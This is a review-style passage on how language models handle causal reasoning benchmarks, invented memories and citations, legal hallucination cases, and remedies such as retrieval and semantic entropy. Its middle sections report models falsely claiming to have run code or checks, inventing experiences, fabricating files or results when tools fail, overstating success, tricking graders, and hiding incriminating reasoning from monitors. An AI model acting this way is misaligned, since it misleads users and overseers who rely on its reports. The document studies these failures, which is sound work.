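Scores have since risen sharply. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLadder questions. GPT-5.5 answered 81.4% correctly without reasoning and 94.7% with it.

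*Caliper* gives two possible reasons why larger models do better on CLadder. They may have learned to make causal inferences, or they may have richer associations with familiar words such as "smoking" and "cancer". Familiar words can't explain much of GPT-5.5's success, since it scored 94.1% on a version of CLadder with nonsense words and 95.2% on one in which the causal relations defy common sense.

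However, Clarke and colleagues found that many questions can be answered with shortcuts. Questions about the average effect of a treatment usually give several probabilities, but comparing the first two almost always gives the right answer. In questions about "collider bias", the answer depends only on whether the question uses "affect" or "not affect". A random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, scored 87% using features such as the length of the question, a few of its numbers and whether it contained certain phrases.

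The models also did well when important information was missing. When the researchers removed the background and the causal diagram, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, so that nobody could calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes in wording could matter far more. On one question that GPT-5.2 had always answered correctly, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made the model answer incorrectly almost every time.

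Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of the questions in their training text. This is plausible, since many copies are online, and four small models learned to score above 94% after training on 16,000 CLadder questions. But the scores on individual types of question fit this explanation less well:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
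|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 58.6% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 88.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should do best on the collider bias questions, where a single phrase reveals the answer. GPT-5.2 did little better than chance on them. In the counterfactual questions, stated rules determine what happens, and the model has to work out what would have happened if one event had been different. The random forest could only guess on these, but all three language models got about nine in ten right. The models may have used a subtler pattern, but the shortcuts the researchers identified can't explain this result.

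The results of the tests with missing information can also be interpreted in more than one way. The list of probabilities often gives clues to the diagram, and a model can sometimes guess the effect of smoking without any numbers. A model without the numbers should say that it can't calculate the answer, but the format allows only "yes" or "no". *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder normally supplies everything a solver needs and therefore measures how accurately a model carries out the reasoning. A high score doesn't show that a model would notice a missing fact in an ordinary conversation.

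Clarke and colleagues also tested models on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions. The GPT models all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, whether they were made in 2023 or 2026 and whether or not they used reasoning, while the random forest scored 79.1%. The researchers take this as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't generalize. However, it is odd that GPT-5.5 did about as well as guessing on questions so similar to ones it answers well. The researchers asked for one-word answers, which may partly explain this.

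### Accepting false causes

Models can also mistake a correlation for a cause before they calculate anything. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) gave three models 100 research abstracts about absurd correlations and asked for news headlines. About a third of the headlines from GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied a cause, as in "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power". Claude 3.5 Sonnet implied a cause least often. All three models did so more often when the prompt suggested that the user already believed in a causal link. These models are now old, and they may have been imitating human headline writers, who also exaggerate.

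*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested a more basic skill, recognizing what kind of causal claim a sentence makes. The models had to classify more than 18,000 sentences based on medical abstracts as claiming a direct cause, a possible cause, a correlation or no relationship. Seven models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters scored between 17.5% and 32.8%, where random guessing would score 25%. The best model, Qwen-7B, usually gave its answer a probability above 95%, so it was badly calibrated as well as inaccurate.

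Half of the sentences came from a collection that the developers of six of the models had used for training, but those models did no better on these sentences than on the rest. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the models lack a structured representation of causes. A simpler explanation is that small, old models are bad at this kind of multiple-choice test. About 42% of the original sentences claimed no relationship, so a program that always answered "no relationship" would have beaten every model. A small classifier trained on labeled examples did the task almost perfectly, so the task isn't especially hard. The results are therefore weak evidence about current chatbots.

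Chang tested six models on 1,360 "causal traps". Each scenario describes a correlation that makes a causal claim tempting, and the model has to say whether the claim is valid. In the answer key, every claim is invalid because of a hidden common cause, a biased sample or a similar problem, so accepting one counts as an error. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 17.3% of the claims, GPT-4 Turbo 12.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.7% and GPT-5.2 3.7% (about 50 scenarios).

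A Claude model accepted only 0.9% of the invalid causal claims. The results table lists it as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the technical appendix lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about a year older. Chang attributes its success to a habit of systematic doubt, because its replies often grant that a claim is plausible and then list what the evidence lacks. But since the correct answer is always "no", a program that rejected every causal claim would score perfectly. The test would have to include valid claims to show whether Claude can distinguish them from invalid ones.

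Of the 42 scenarios that fooled at least four of the six models, 33 were about history. Chang suggests this is because historical writing often presents a single cause as established fact. The theorems about rare facts assume that the training text contains no errors, but here the text may itself be a source of unsupported explanations, which a model would learn by predicting the text well.

Every model was marked wrong on the same six scenarios, all of which have debatable answers. Chang recommends that experts review three of them. In another, the models accepted the claim that government monetary policy caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s, which is also the standard explanation. The other two involve people who suspect that an improvement after an unusually bad result would have happened anyway. The models accepted this too, and the benchmark's explanation for marking them wrong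 largely supports the same suspicion. Removing all six scenarios would lower GPT-5.2's error rate only slightly, to about 3.3%.

### Plausible explanations and working fixes

Many causal questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, have no answer key. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 open-ended causal questions from online forums and other sources. GPT-5.4 broke each answer down into causal links, checked whether the answer's text supported each link, and graded the whole answer against a list of criteria. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models tested, at 64.6%, and all six did better on science and technology than on history and society.

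GPT-5.4 both extracted the links and judged them, so it may have marked some as unsupported because it misread the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that a third of GPT-5.5's explanations were false. Wang and colleagues also say that the link score doesn't fully measure whether the links hold in the real world. A coherent and thorough answer could score well and still be wrong.

Explanations are easier to check when a model acts on them. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had Claude Opus 4.5 try to improve a computer system's performance. At each step, the model named a likely cause of poor performance, chose a change and received new measurements. The study counted an action as successful if performance improved, and an explanation as correct if the measurement it referred to changed as predicted.

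| Task | Successful actions | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Making compiled programs run faster | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning the training of a small neural network | 60% | 90% |

Claude attributed the slowness of one compiled program to frequent cache misses, which force the processor to fetch data from slower memory. Its changes made the program up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so something else must have caused the improvement. For the neural network, Claude correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its fix increased the error on new data by about 50%.

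Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference comes from what the model can observe. Hardware counters give only indirect signs of what a processor is doing, so Claude relies on common advice about compilers, which often works for reasons other than the one it gives. In the second task, it can see the relevant quantities directly. This explanation fits the results, but the two tasks also differ in other ways, and two tasks can't establish a general rule. The scoring is also rough, because a measurement can change by coincidence and a correct explanation can involve something that none of the counters measures.

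Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, avoided that problem by simulating the systems, so they knew every cause. In their main test, an agent has 15 experiments to find out why the output of a greenhouse, data center or other system has fallen, with about 25 controls to choose from. It then recommends a fix and describes the mechanism. A fix counts as successful if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix the researchers found in their own search.

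The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so causal facts memorized from text are of little use. This makes the test more relevant to the "causal parrots" debate than most others. These are the shares of 54 systems in which each model reached each stage on its first run:

| Model | Tested a relevant control on its own | Recommended a working fix | Also described the mechanism correctly |
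|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 39% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 2% | 2% |
| All 12 models | 55% | 20% | 11% |

Averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra produced both a working fix and a correct description for 43% of the systems, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. The two GPT models can evidently learn about an unfamiliar system by experimenting on it and describe much of what they find. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim that a language model can only repeat causal facts from its training text.

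A working fix is only limited evidence that a model understands the mechanism. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, then tested them, fixed 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra over three runs. The program described the mechanism poorly, and only 55% of the models' working fixes came with a correct description. Some of the other descriptions named a wrong cause, while some only left out a misleading correlation that they should have listed. The scoring also doesn't account for whether the agent expressed doubt, so not all of these errors are hallucinations.

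### Inability, or an ability left unused

A wrong answer may mean that a model can't make an inference, or that it can but doesn't. One way to tell is to change the prompt or the tools and see whether the right answer appears.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, looked at premises that contradict what a model has stored. If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? To answer, a model must set aside one fact, that Paris is in France, while keeping another, that the tower is in Paris. The researchers gave GPT-4o causal premises and asked yes-or-no questions about their consequences, with these approximate results:

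| The premise | Example | Step-by-step reasoning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | Over 95% | Nearly 100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 80% | 85% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | 50% | 75% |
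| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | 75% | 90% |

GPT-4o usually combined a premise with stored knowledge successfully when the two were compatible, but did no better than guessing when they conflicted. Fine-tuning on only 160 examples reversed half of this drop in performance, which suggests that the ability was already partly there. But the model could also have learned a cruder rule, such as always following the premise. Yamin and colleagues saw this in a small transformer trained on artificial facts. After fine-tuning, it followed relevant premises well, but irrelevant ones often changed its answer too.

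GPT-4o dates from 2024. GPT-5.5 scored 95.2% on the version of CLadder that defies common sense, which suggests that newer models follow strange premises much better. However, CLadder gives the model all the information it needs, while the question about the Eiffel Tower also requires stored knowledge. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) finds a similar problem with real public policies, using published research as the answer key. Models can use causal knowledge, but they fail when they have to override an intuitive answer. *METER* (2026) tests all three of Pearl's levels with the same background text. It reports that irrelevant details distract models on the simplest tasks, and that their answers on harder tasks often aren't faithful to the text.

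Chang tried to correct the models after they had fallen for a trap. GPT-5.2 changed its answer in 24.5% of cases when asked "Are you sure?" and in 77.6% when given a specific criticism, such as that it had ignored selection bias. But the second prompt also told the model that its earlier answer was incorrect, which gives away the right answer when the only choices are "yes" and "no". The higher rate therefore does not establish that the model had an ability it wasn't using.

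The experiments by Chen and colleagues are better evidence, because they changed the models' working conditions without giving hints. Normally, an agent repairing a system could see only its latest result and its own notes. When agents could see the full history, the share of systems that GPT-6 Astra both fixed and correctly described rose from 41% to 56%, and Qwen3.8-27B's share rose from 4% to 19%. Some of these two models' failures therefore came from losing track of evidence they had already collected. GPT-6.1 Sol showed no such gain.

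The results also depended on how the researchers organized the work. In a second test, the agents answered 70 questions about causes, effects and the best decision in simulated systems, with four turns per question. GPT-6 Astra scored 77% when one prompt covered the whole task and it could write code, but 41% when separate stages handled planning, analysis and interpretation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% with separate stages, although it had repaired almost none of the failing systems. It could answer causal questions that others had posed, but it rarely worked out for itself what to test.

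No model found a working fix more than 6% of the time when a system had two independent causes of failure, or when it needed a treatment that helped one group and harmed another. The second kind of system resembles world B with a blood test available, because the agent can measure which group each unit belongs to. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired none of 60 such systems. In three of them, it wrote the right policy for the two groups but left out the fix for a second cause.

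## Observation of systems in use: invented memories and references

When an AI system finishes a task, it usually reports what it did, such as which tests it ran or which files it opened. Users rarely watch every step, so they have to trust much of the report. These reports are memory claims, and anyone with a full log of the session can check them.

### A laptop that didn't exist

In April 2025 the nonprofit lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Neil Chowdhury, Daniel Johnson and colleagues. They tested a version of OpenAI's o3 that could only write text and had no tool for running code, but it often wrote that it had run code.

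The researchers first noticed o3 making false claims about its actions in their own conversations with it. To find more examples, they had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, play a user who asks o3 for something that requires code and then asks how o3 did it. They used language models to search the transcripts for these false claims.

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a large prime number. o3 gave an answer and said it had tested the number with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 said it had miscopied it from another window and could no longer recover the real one. In another conversation, o3 said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer. It had no laptop, and had not run any code or copied any results. Each time the user challenged it, o3 produced more false memories to support the first.

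Claude's job was to provoke such claims, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them. The comparison between models is more informative, because the same simulated user questioned all of them. OpenAI's reasoning models, including o1 and o3-mini, falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did, which don't write out hidden reasoning before they answer.

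OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on safety tests of o3's successor, acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported tasks as complete when they weren't, and fabricated "prior experiences".

### Why a model might invent its own past

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that discarded reasoning is part of the cause. The chain of thought that led to o3's first answer was no longer in the context when the user asked a follow-up question. A user who asks "How did you find that number?" assumes there is a method to describe, but the model has no record of how it produced the number. This can explain why o3 defended its claims so inventively, but not why it made the first claim, when its reasoning was still available.

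Rewards for outcomes could explain the first claim. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model gets no reward for admitting that it can't run code, just as it gets no credit on most tests for abstaining. OpenAI gives a similar account, in which models learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. Losing access to tools may also have contributed. If o3 could usually run code during training, "I ran this in Python" was usually true there, and o3 may have kept saying it when it no longer had the tool.

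Neither account explains claims that would earn no reward. Users reported that o3 sometimes said it had spent a weekend or an afternoon reading a document. Readers would not believe this of a chatbot, and would not think better of the answer if they did. But a person given the same document could plausibly say it, and the training text contains many first-person accounts of people's work. Imitation therefore fits these cases better than a trick learned through reward.

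Imitation alone doesn't explain why the reasoning models made more false claims, since GPT-4o also learned from human text. The most likely explanation is that models learn to produce such claims in pretraining, and later training either discourages them or fails to. Researchers outside OpenAI can't test this, because they would have to train copies of o3 with different rewards.

### Questions about images that weren't there

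In a cleaner test of the same tendency, OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and asked the questions anyway. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

A model cannot determine from its weights or context how many lines a deleted chart contained, so any confident number it gives is unsupported. The test therefore doesn't require a theory of what the model knows.

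OpenAI also broke the web browsing tool, so that every call returned an error, and set coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, such as a missing network connection. It counted a reply as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the same types of test give a less encouraging picture of progress:

| Share of deceptive replies | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
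|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing charts | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 89%, depending on the instructions |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The figures come from separate publications and OpenAI may have changed the tests in between, so small differences between GPT-5 and its successors mean little, but the rise on missing charts is too large to dismiss. OpenAI traced part of it to prompts with strict format instructions, such as to output only an integer. GPT-5.2 followed the format, which left no room to mention that the chart was missing, and it answered 88.8% of these questions. With looser instructions it still answered 54%. GPT-5.1 answered about 34% with either kind of instruction, so the format can't explain the whole rise.

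GPT-5 had a low rate on the missing-chart test, which closely resembles tasks it was trained on. During training, OpenAI gave it impossible tasks, including requests with important content removed and tasks with disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. On AbstentionBench, a broader collection of unanswerable and badly posed questions written by other researchers, GPT-5 recognized 53% of the cases in which it should abstain, compared with 44% for o3. So the training greatly reduced invention in situations like the ones it covered but had a much smaller effect elsewhere.

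Some replies that OpenAI counts as failures in the coding tests are also fairly harmless. When a task didn't match the program GPT-5.2 was working on, the model tended to write the missing program from scratch. OpenAI calls this unintended but arguably benign, because the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success.

### Invented results in agents' work

An agent, a model that takes a series of actions with tools, can mislead users through its actions as well as its statements. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks in which something was wrong, such as a broken tool or a source that didn't match the request. Without telling the user, the agents typically guessed results, ran baseless simulations, switched to other sources, or fabricated files.

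A fabricated file could do more lasting harm than a false sentence. If a model opens the file in a later session, the contents will look like real data, and a report based on them will be wrong even if it describes the file accurately.

Agents also misattribute real work. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), researchers took records of coding sessions inside the company, cut each one off before the last turn, and had GPT-5.5 continue. GPT-5.5 acted as though work that already existed was its own more often than its predecessor did. This mistake is easy to make from a transcript because a program's text doesn't show who wrote it. Nearly all the problems the researchers found in these sessions were low severity.

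Newer models do better on tests of this kind. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave misleading reports in coding tasks four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. These included false claims to have completed actions or made checks. GPT-5.6 Sol was also ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra not to mention that a search tool was unavailable. These ratios don't show how common the problem still is, because a fall from 40% to 4% and one from 1% to 0.1% are both tenfold.

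Another OpenAI test measured absolute rates, but for a wider range of behavior. Researchers replayed 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, and a monitoring model flagged minor problems in 13.6% of GPT-6 Astra's turns and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Typical problems were overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, but the monitor also flagged other faults, such as going beyond what the user had asked for.

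### Counting false reports in real conversations

The figures for real ChatGPT conversations come closest to what users experience. GPT-5.2's rate of 1.6% is about one reply in 60. OpenAI counts several kinds of misrepresentation in this rate, including lying about which tools the model ran or what they returned, inventing facts or citations, and claiming to be working in the background when it was not. The rate also covers cheating on tasks, so the figure for invented memories alone must be lower than the total the monitor detected.

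The monitor may also miss some cases, because it looks for deception by reading the model's chain of thought. In the o1 family, this reasoning was sometimes very revealing. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a test in which researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. The chain of thought stated that the model couldn't open web addresses, but the answer left this out and gave made-up links. A monitor can easily catch a case like that, but it has much less evidence if a model writes a false memory without first reasoning about whether it is true, as pure imitation would lead it to do.

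This problem may be getting worse. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If less deception is detected in a new model, part of the reason could therefore be that its chain of thought reveals less.

OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-5.5 for fabricated facts more often than it flagged the previous model, but the company suspects that many of the flags were false alarms, caused by removing personal details from the conversations to protect privacy. Presumably, a name that the model correctly repeats from the user's message can look invented once it has been removed from that message.

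### Errors in saved memories

Chatbots that save notes between conversations can also make false memory claims because the application saved a note incorrectly. Suppose a user mentions that her sister is thinking of moving to Lisbon, and the application saves "sister lives in Lisbon". A month later the chatbot asks how the sister likes it there. Training the model to admit when a record is missing wouldn't prevent this error, because the claim matches the only record it has.

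*HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory systems, separately tests whether a system extracts the right information from long conversations, updates its notes when the information changes, and then answers questions correctly. The systems tested tended to make errors in the first two stages, and these errors accumulated and carried over into the answers. Testing only the final answers would have made the model look responsible for errors already in its notes.

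Errors in updating are particularly hard for users to notice because the saved note was once true. If a user's sister moves to Lisbon and later leaves, a system that recorded the move but not the departure will still state, without hedging, that she lives there.

### Remembering and guessing

People invent memories too, but they can often check an answer against their memory of events, which psychologists call episodic memory. Models seem to lack this check. Someone asked for a colleague's birthday may recall the party or signing the card. If she recalls nothing of the kind, she has a reason to say that she doesn't know.

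A model's weights contain no comparable record of where or when the model read a fact. When asked for a birthday, the model chooses a date from a set of probabilities, whether the birthday appeared in a thousand documents or in none. According to this argument, models hallucinate because, without memories of learning facts, they can't distinguish recall from guessing.

The argument exaggerates how much people depend on episodes. Hardly anyone remembers learning that Paris is the capital of France, but nobody who knows it feels that they are guessing. The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished "remembering" something from "knowing" it, and much of what people are sure of is in the second category. Recalled episodes can also be false. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake". Many later said they remembered hearing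 "sleep", which wasn't on the list.

Models also have some means of telling remembering from guessing, even without any record of episodes. Their internal activity often differs between familiar and unfamiliar names, and the small models that Kim and colleagues tested could express doubt about most facts they couldn't recall when an instruction invited them to.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Recognizing a name doesn't mean knowing a particular fact about the person, which is how Claude credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. A person who knew of Karpathy could ask herself whether she had ever seen a paper with his name on it. If she couldn't remember one, that would warn her not to rely on the name being familiar. The argument therefore explains errors about familiar subjects better than errors about strangers, where not recognizing the name should be enough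 to prompt an "I don't know".

The lack of a record explains false memory claims least well when they concern the current session, because the model does have a record of those events. When OpenAI broke the browsing tool, the error messages were in the context, but o3 still gave deceptive replies 61% of the time. GPT-5 did so 11% of the time with the same kind of record available. The difference was in how the models used the record, most likely because of OpenAI's training for impossible tasks. A missing record matters more when the application has deleted the model's earlier reasoning or summarized a long conversation, because even a model that reports only what its context shows would then have to say that the information is no longer available.

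### An invented precedent

A reference can contain both an invented fact and an invented memory. A lawyer who cites a case asserts that it exists and implies that somebody has read it. If a language model wrote the citation from its weights, the implication that somebody has read the case is false even if the case is real.

References are also unusually easy to get wrong. In the *Nature* article *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, the AI researcher Akari Asai reports that GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations, about half as many as GPT-4o. OpenAI found errors in only 1.4% of the claims that GPT-5 made offline about people, places and other topics. Part of the difference may be that a citation has several parts, all of which must be right. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each of the author, title, journal, year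 and page right, about 41% of its citations will contain an error.

Sarkar uses the best-known case to show the danger of asking a model to check itself. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had filed it too late. Mata's lawyers replied with a brief that cited several helpful precedents that ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

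Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the court. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they submitted what looked like excerpts from the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too. As with o3's lost prime number, a request for evidence led the model to invent more.

In June 2023 Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the false decisions. On the same day he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

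Newspapers around the world covered the case, and the programmer Simon Willison thought at the time that it would teach lawyers to be careful. Two years later, in the blog post *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

### More than two thousand court decisions

Willison's post is about a database of the same name, which the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains. The April 2026 version of *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,352 cases. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives the total on 4 June as 1,545. By 10 October it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill's count from the database's page. The database grew by an average of about five cases a day between June and October.

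Charlotin includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries involve fake citations, and some involve other kinds of AI-generated argument. He warns that the full number of fake citations in court filings is necessarily larger.

AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 for AI-generated errors and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in law. The judge wrote that lawyers could no longer plead ignorance of the risks, but he granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits, though their credibility is "in tatters".

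Linda Kevins, a judge on New York State's Supreme Court, warned in January 2026 that invented citations waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money. They can also damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote, she said.

Invented references also appear outside the courts. The accounting firm KPMG withdrew a report over them in June 2026. Charlotin's total counts only legal decisions, so it excludes such withdrawals. If a firm corrects a report before anyone notices, there is no public record of the error.

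### Why the count isn't a rate

Nobody knows how many court filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, so the 2,184 cases can't be turned into an error rate. The growth in the total is also hard to interpret. Suppose that over a year the number of AI-assisted filings doubles, and that courts and opposing lawyers go from catching a fifth of the invented citations to catching two-fifths. Even if better models and more careful checking halve the number of invented citations per filing, the number of new cases will double.

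A court may also rule months after a party files a brief, and the party may have used an old or free model at the time. A decision from October 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the best models of that month.

Developers can better calculate a rate because they have conversations with and without errors. OpenAI used a language model with web access to look for factual errors in answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT use. With browsing enabled, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including legal and regulatory questions. The checker is imperfect. An earlier version agreed with human reviewers on whether a claim was factual 75% of the time, although OpenAI's inspection of the disagreements suggested that the checker tended to find more of the real errors than the reviewers did.

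An error rate below 1% is compatible with thousands of court cases. If each factual claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a brief with 50 claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. Longer answers can also hide improvements in the accuracy of individual claims. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each one.

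## Trials of remedies for questions about rare facts

Developers can reduce invented facts by giving a model the missing information or by getting it to abstain. Supplying the right information can correct a wrong answer, while abstaining only removes it. Abstaining usually removes some right answers too, because no method can tell exactly which answers are wrong. A trial of an abstention method therefore needs to report how many wrong answers and how many right answers it removed.

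### Looking the answer up

Retrieval and web search greatly improve accuracy on SimpleQA. GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly from its weights, while a version with web search reached 90% and GPT-5 with search and reasoning reached 95.1%, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). About 3% of the questions are faulty, so scores can hardly rise further.

SimpleQA suits search engines because each question has one short answer. The HalluHard conversations, which call for long, sourced answers, are harder. Fan and colleagues tested two models on them with and without search. The table gives the percentage of claims they counted as hallucinations or, for coding, the percentage of responses that contained one.

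| | GPT-5.2 with reasoning: no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning: search | Claude Opus 4.5: no search | Claude Opus 4.5: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered both averages, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal cases and Claude did slightly worse on coding. Both differences could easily be chance, since each figure comes from at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses. The results show that search can fail to help, but not that it makes either model worse.

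Search was better at preventing invented references than at preventing false accounts of real ones. On research questions, it reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the cited source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude, faulty references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%.

The models often couldn't open PDFs of research papers, so they may have described papers they had not read. Fan and colleagues noticed that GPT cited more research papers and Claude more encyclopedias, which are easier to open. Claude's lower hallucination rate may therefore be partly due to its choice of sources. The test also counts a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, so these rates probably overstate how much of the text was false.

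A search tool also helps only if the model uses it. In a separate test without search, Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items. A real but obscure paper has probably left some trace in the training text, which may be enough to prompt a guess but not enough to make it correct. An application that searches only when the model seems unsure could therefore skip the search on questions about real but obscure items.

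### When the search finds the wrong page

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, divides retrieval into three decisions: what evidence to look for, which source to trust, and which passages to use. A mistake in any of them can produce the same wrong answer.

To answer where a novelist's sister was born, the system must first identify the sister. If it picks the wrong woman, its later searches may return accurate and consistent information about her, making the wrong answer look well supported. Agreement between pages can also mislead, because several may have copied the same article.

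One proposed safeguard is to label each passage with its origin, so the model can distinguish web pages from model-generated text. In a trial that Huang reports, these labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another. The overall gain was 0.6 points.

A search that finds nothing useful can make a model less accurate than it would be without searching. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes an experiment in which researchers let models search an index after removing every page that supported the answers. All the models did worse than they had with no tools. MiniMax M2.5's accuracy fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6's from 25.5% to 2.3%. The models must have been able to give many of the lost answers from their weights.

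Accuracy alone doesn't show how bad this is, because a model that replied "I found no evidence for this" would lose points without misleading anyone. If the models instead took answers from irrelevant pages, the search replaced right answers with hallucinations.

A model can also receive the right page and disregard it. Context-aware decoding, one of the methods in Huang's review, addresses this by comparing the model's predictions with and without the page. One version gives each possible next word the score

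2 × log(probability with the page) − log(probability without the page)

Suppose a page says that a bridge opened in 1931. Without the page, the model gives 1931 a probability of 5% and 1913 a probability of 60%. With it, the probabilities are 50% and 40%. Squaring each year's probability with the page and dividing by its probability without the page gives a weight of 0.5² ÷ 0.05 = 5 for 1931 and 0.4² ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.27 for 1913. If these are the only two candidates, the model now chooses 1931 about 95% of the time.

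This helps if the page is right, but if 1931 is a misprint, the method makes the model more likely to repeat it. The method also requires two predictions for every word, which roughly doubles the computation needed to write the answer.

### Asking more than once

When a model guesses, its answers tend to vary. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used this in a detection method called semantic entropy, which they published in *Nature* in 2024. The method samples several answers to the same question, uses a language model to group those with the same meaning, and calculates

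H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. These are the results for ten answers to a question about a birthday:

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten wordings of "3 May" | 0 |
| Nine for 3 May, one for 4 May | 0.33 |
| Five for 3 May, three for 4 May, two for 12 June | 1.03 |
| Ten different dates | 2.30 |

The grouping is essential. Without it, ten wordings of "3 May" would also score 2.30, as if the model had named ten different dates.

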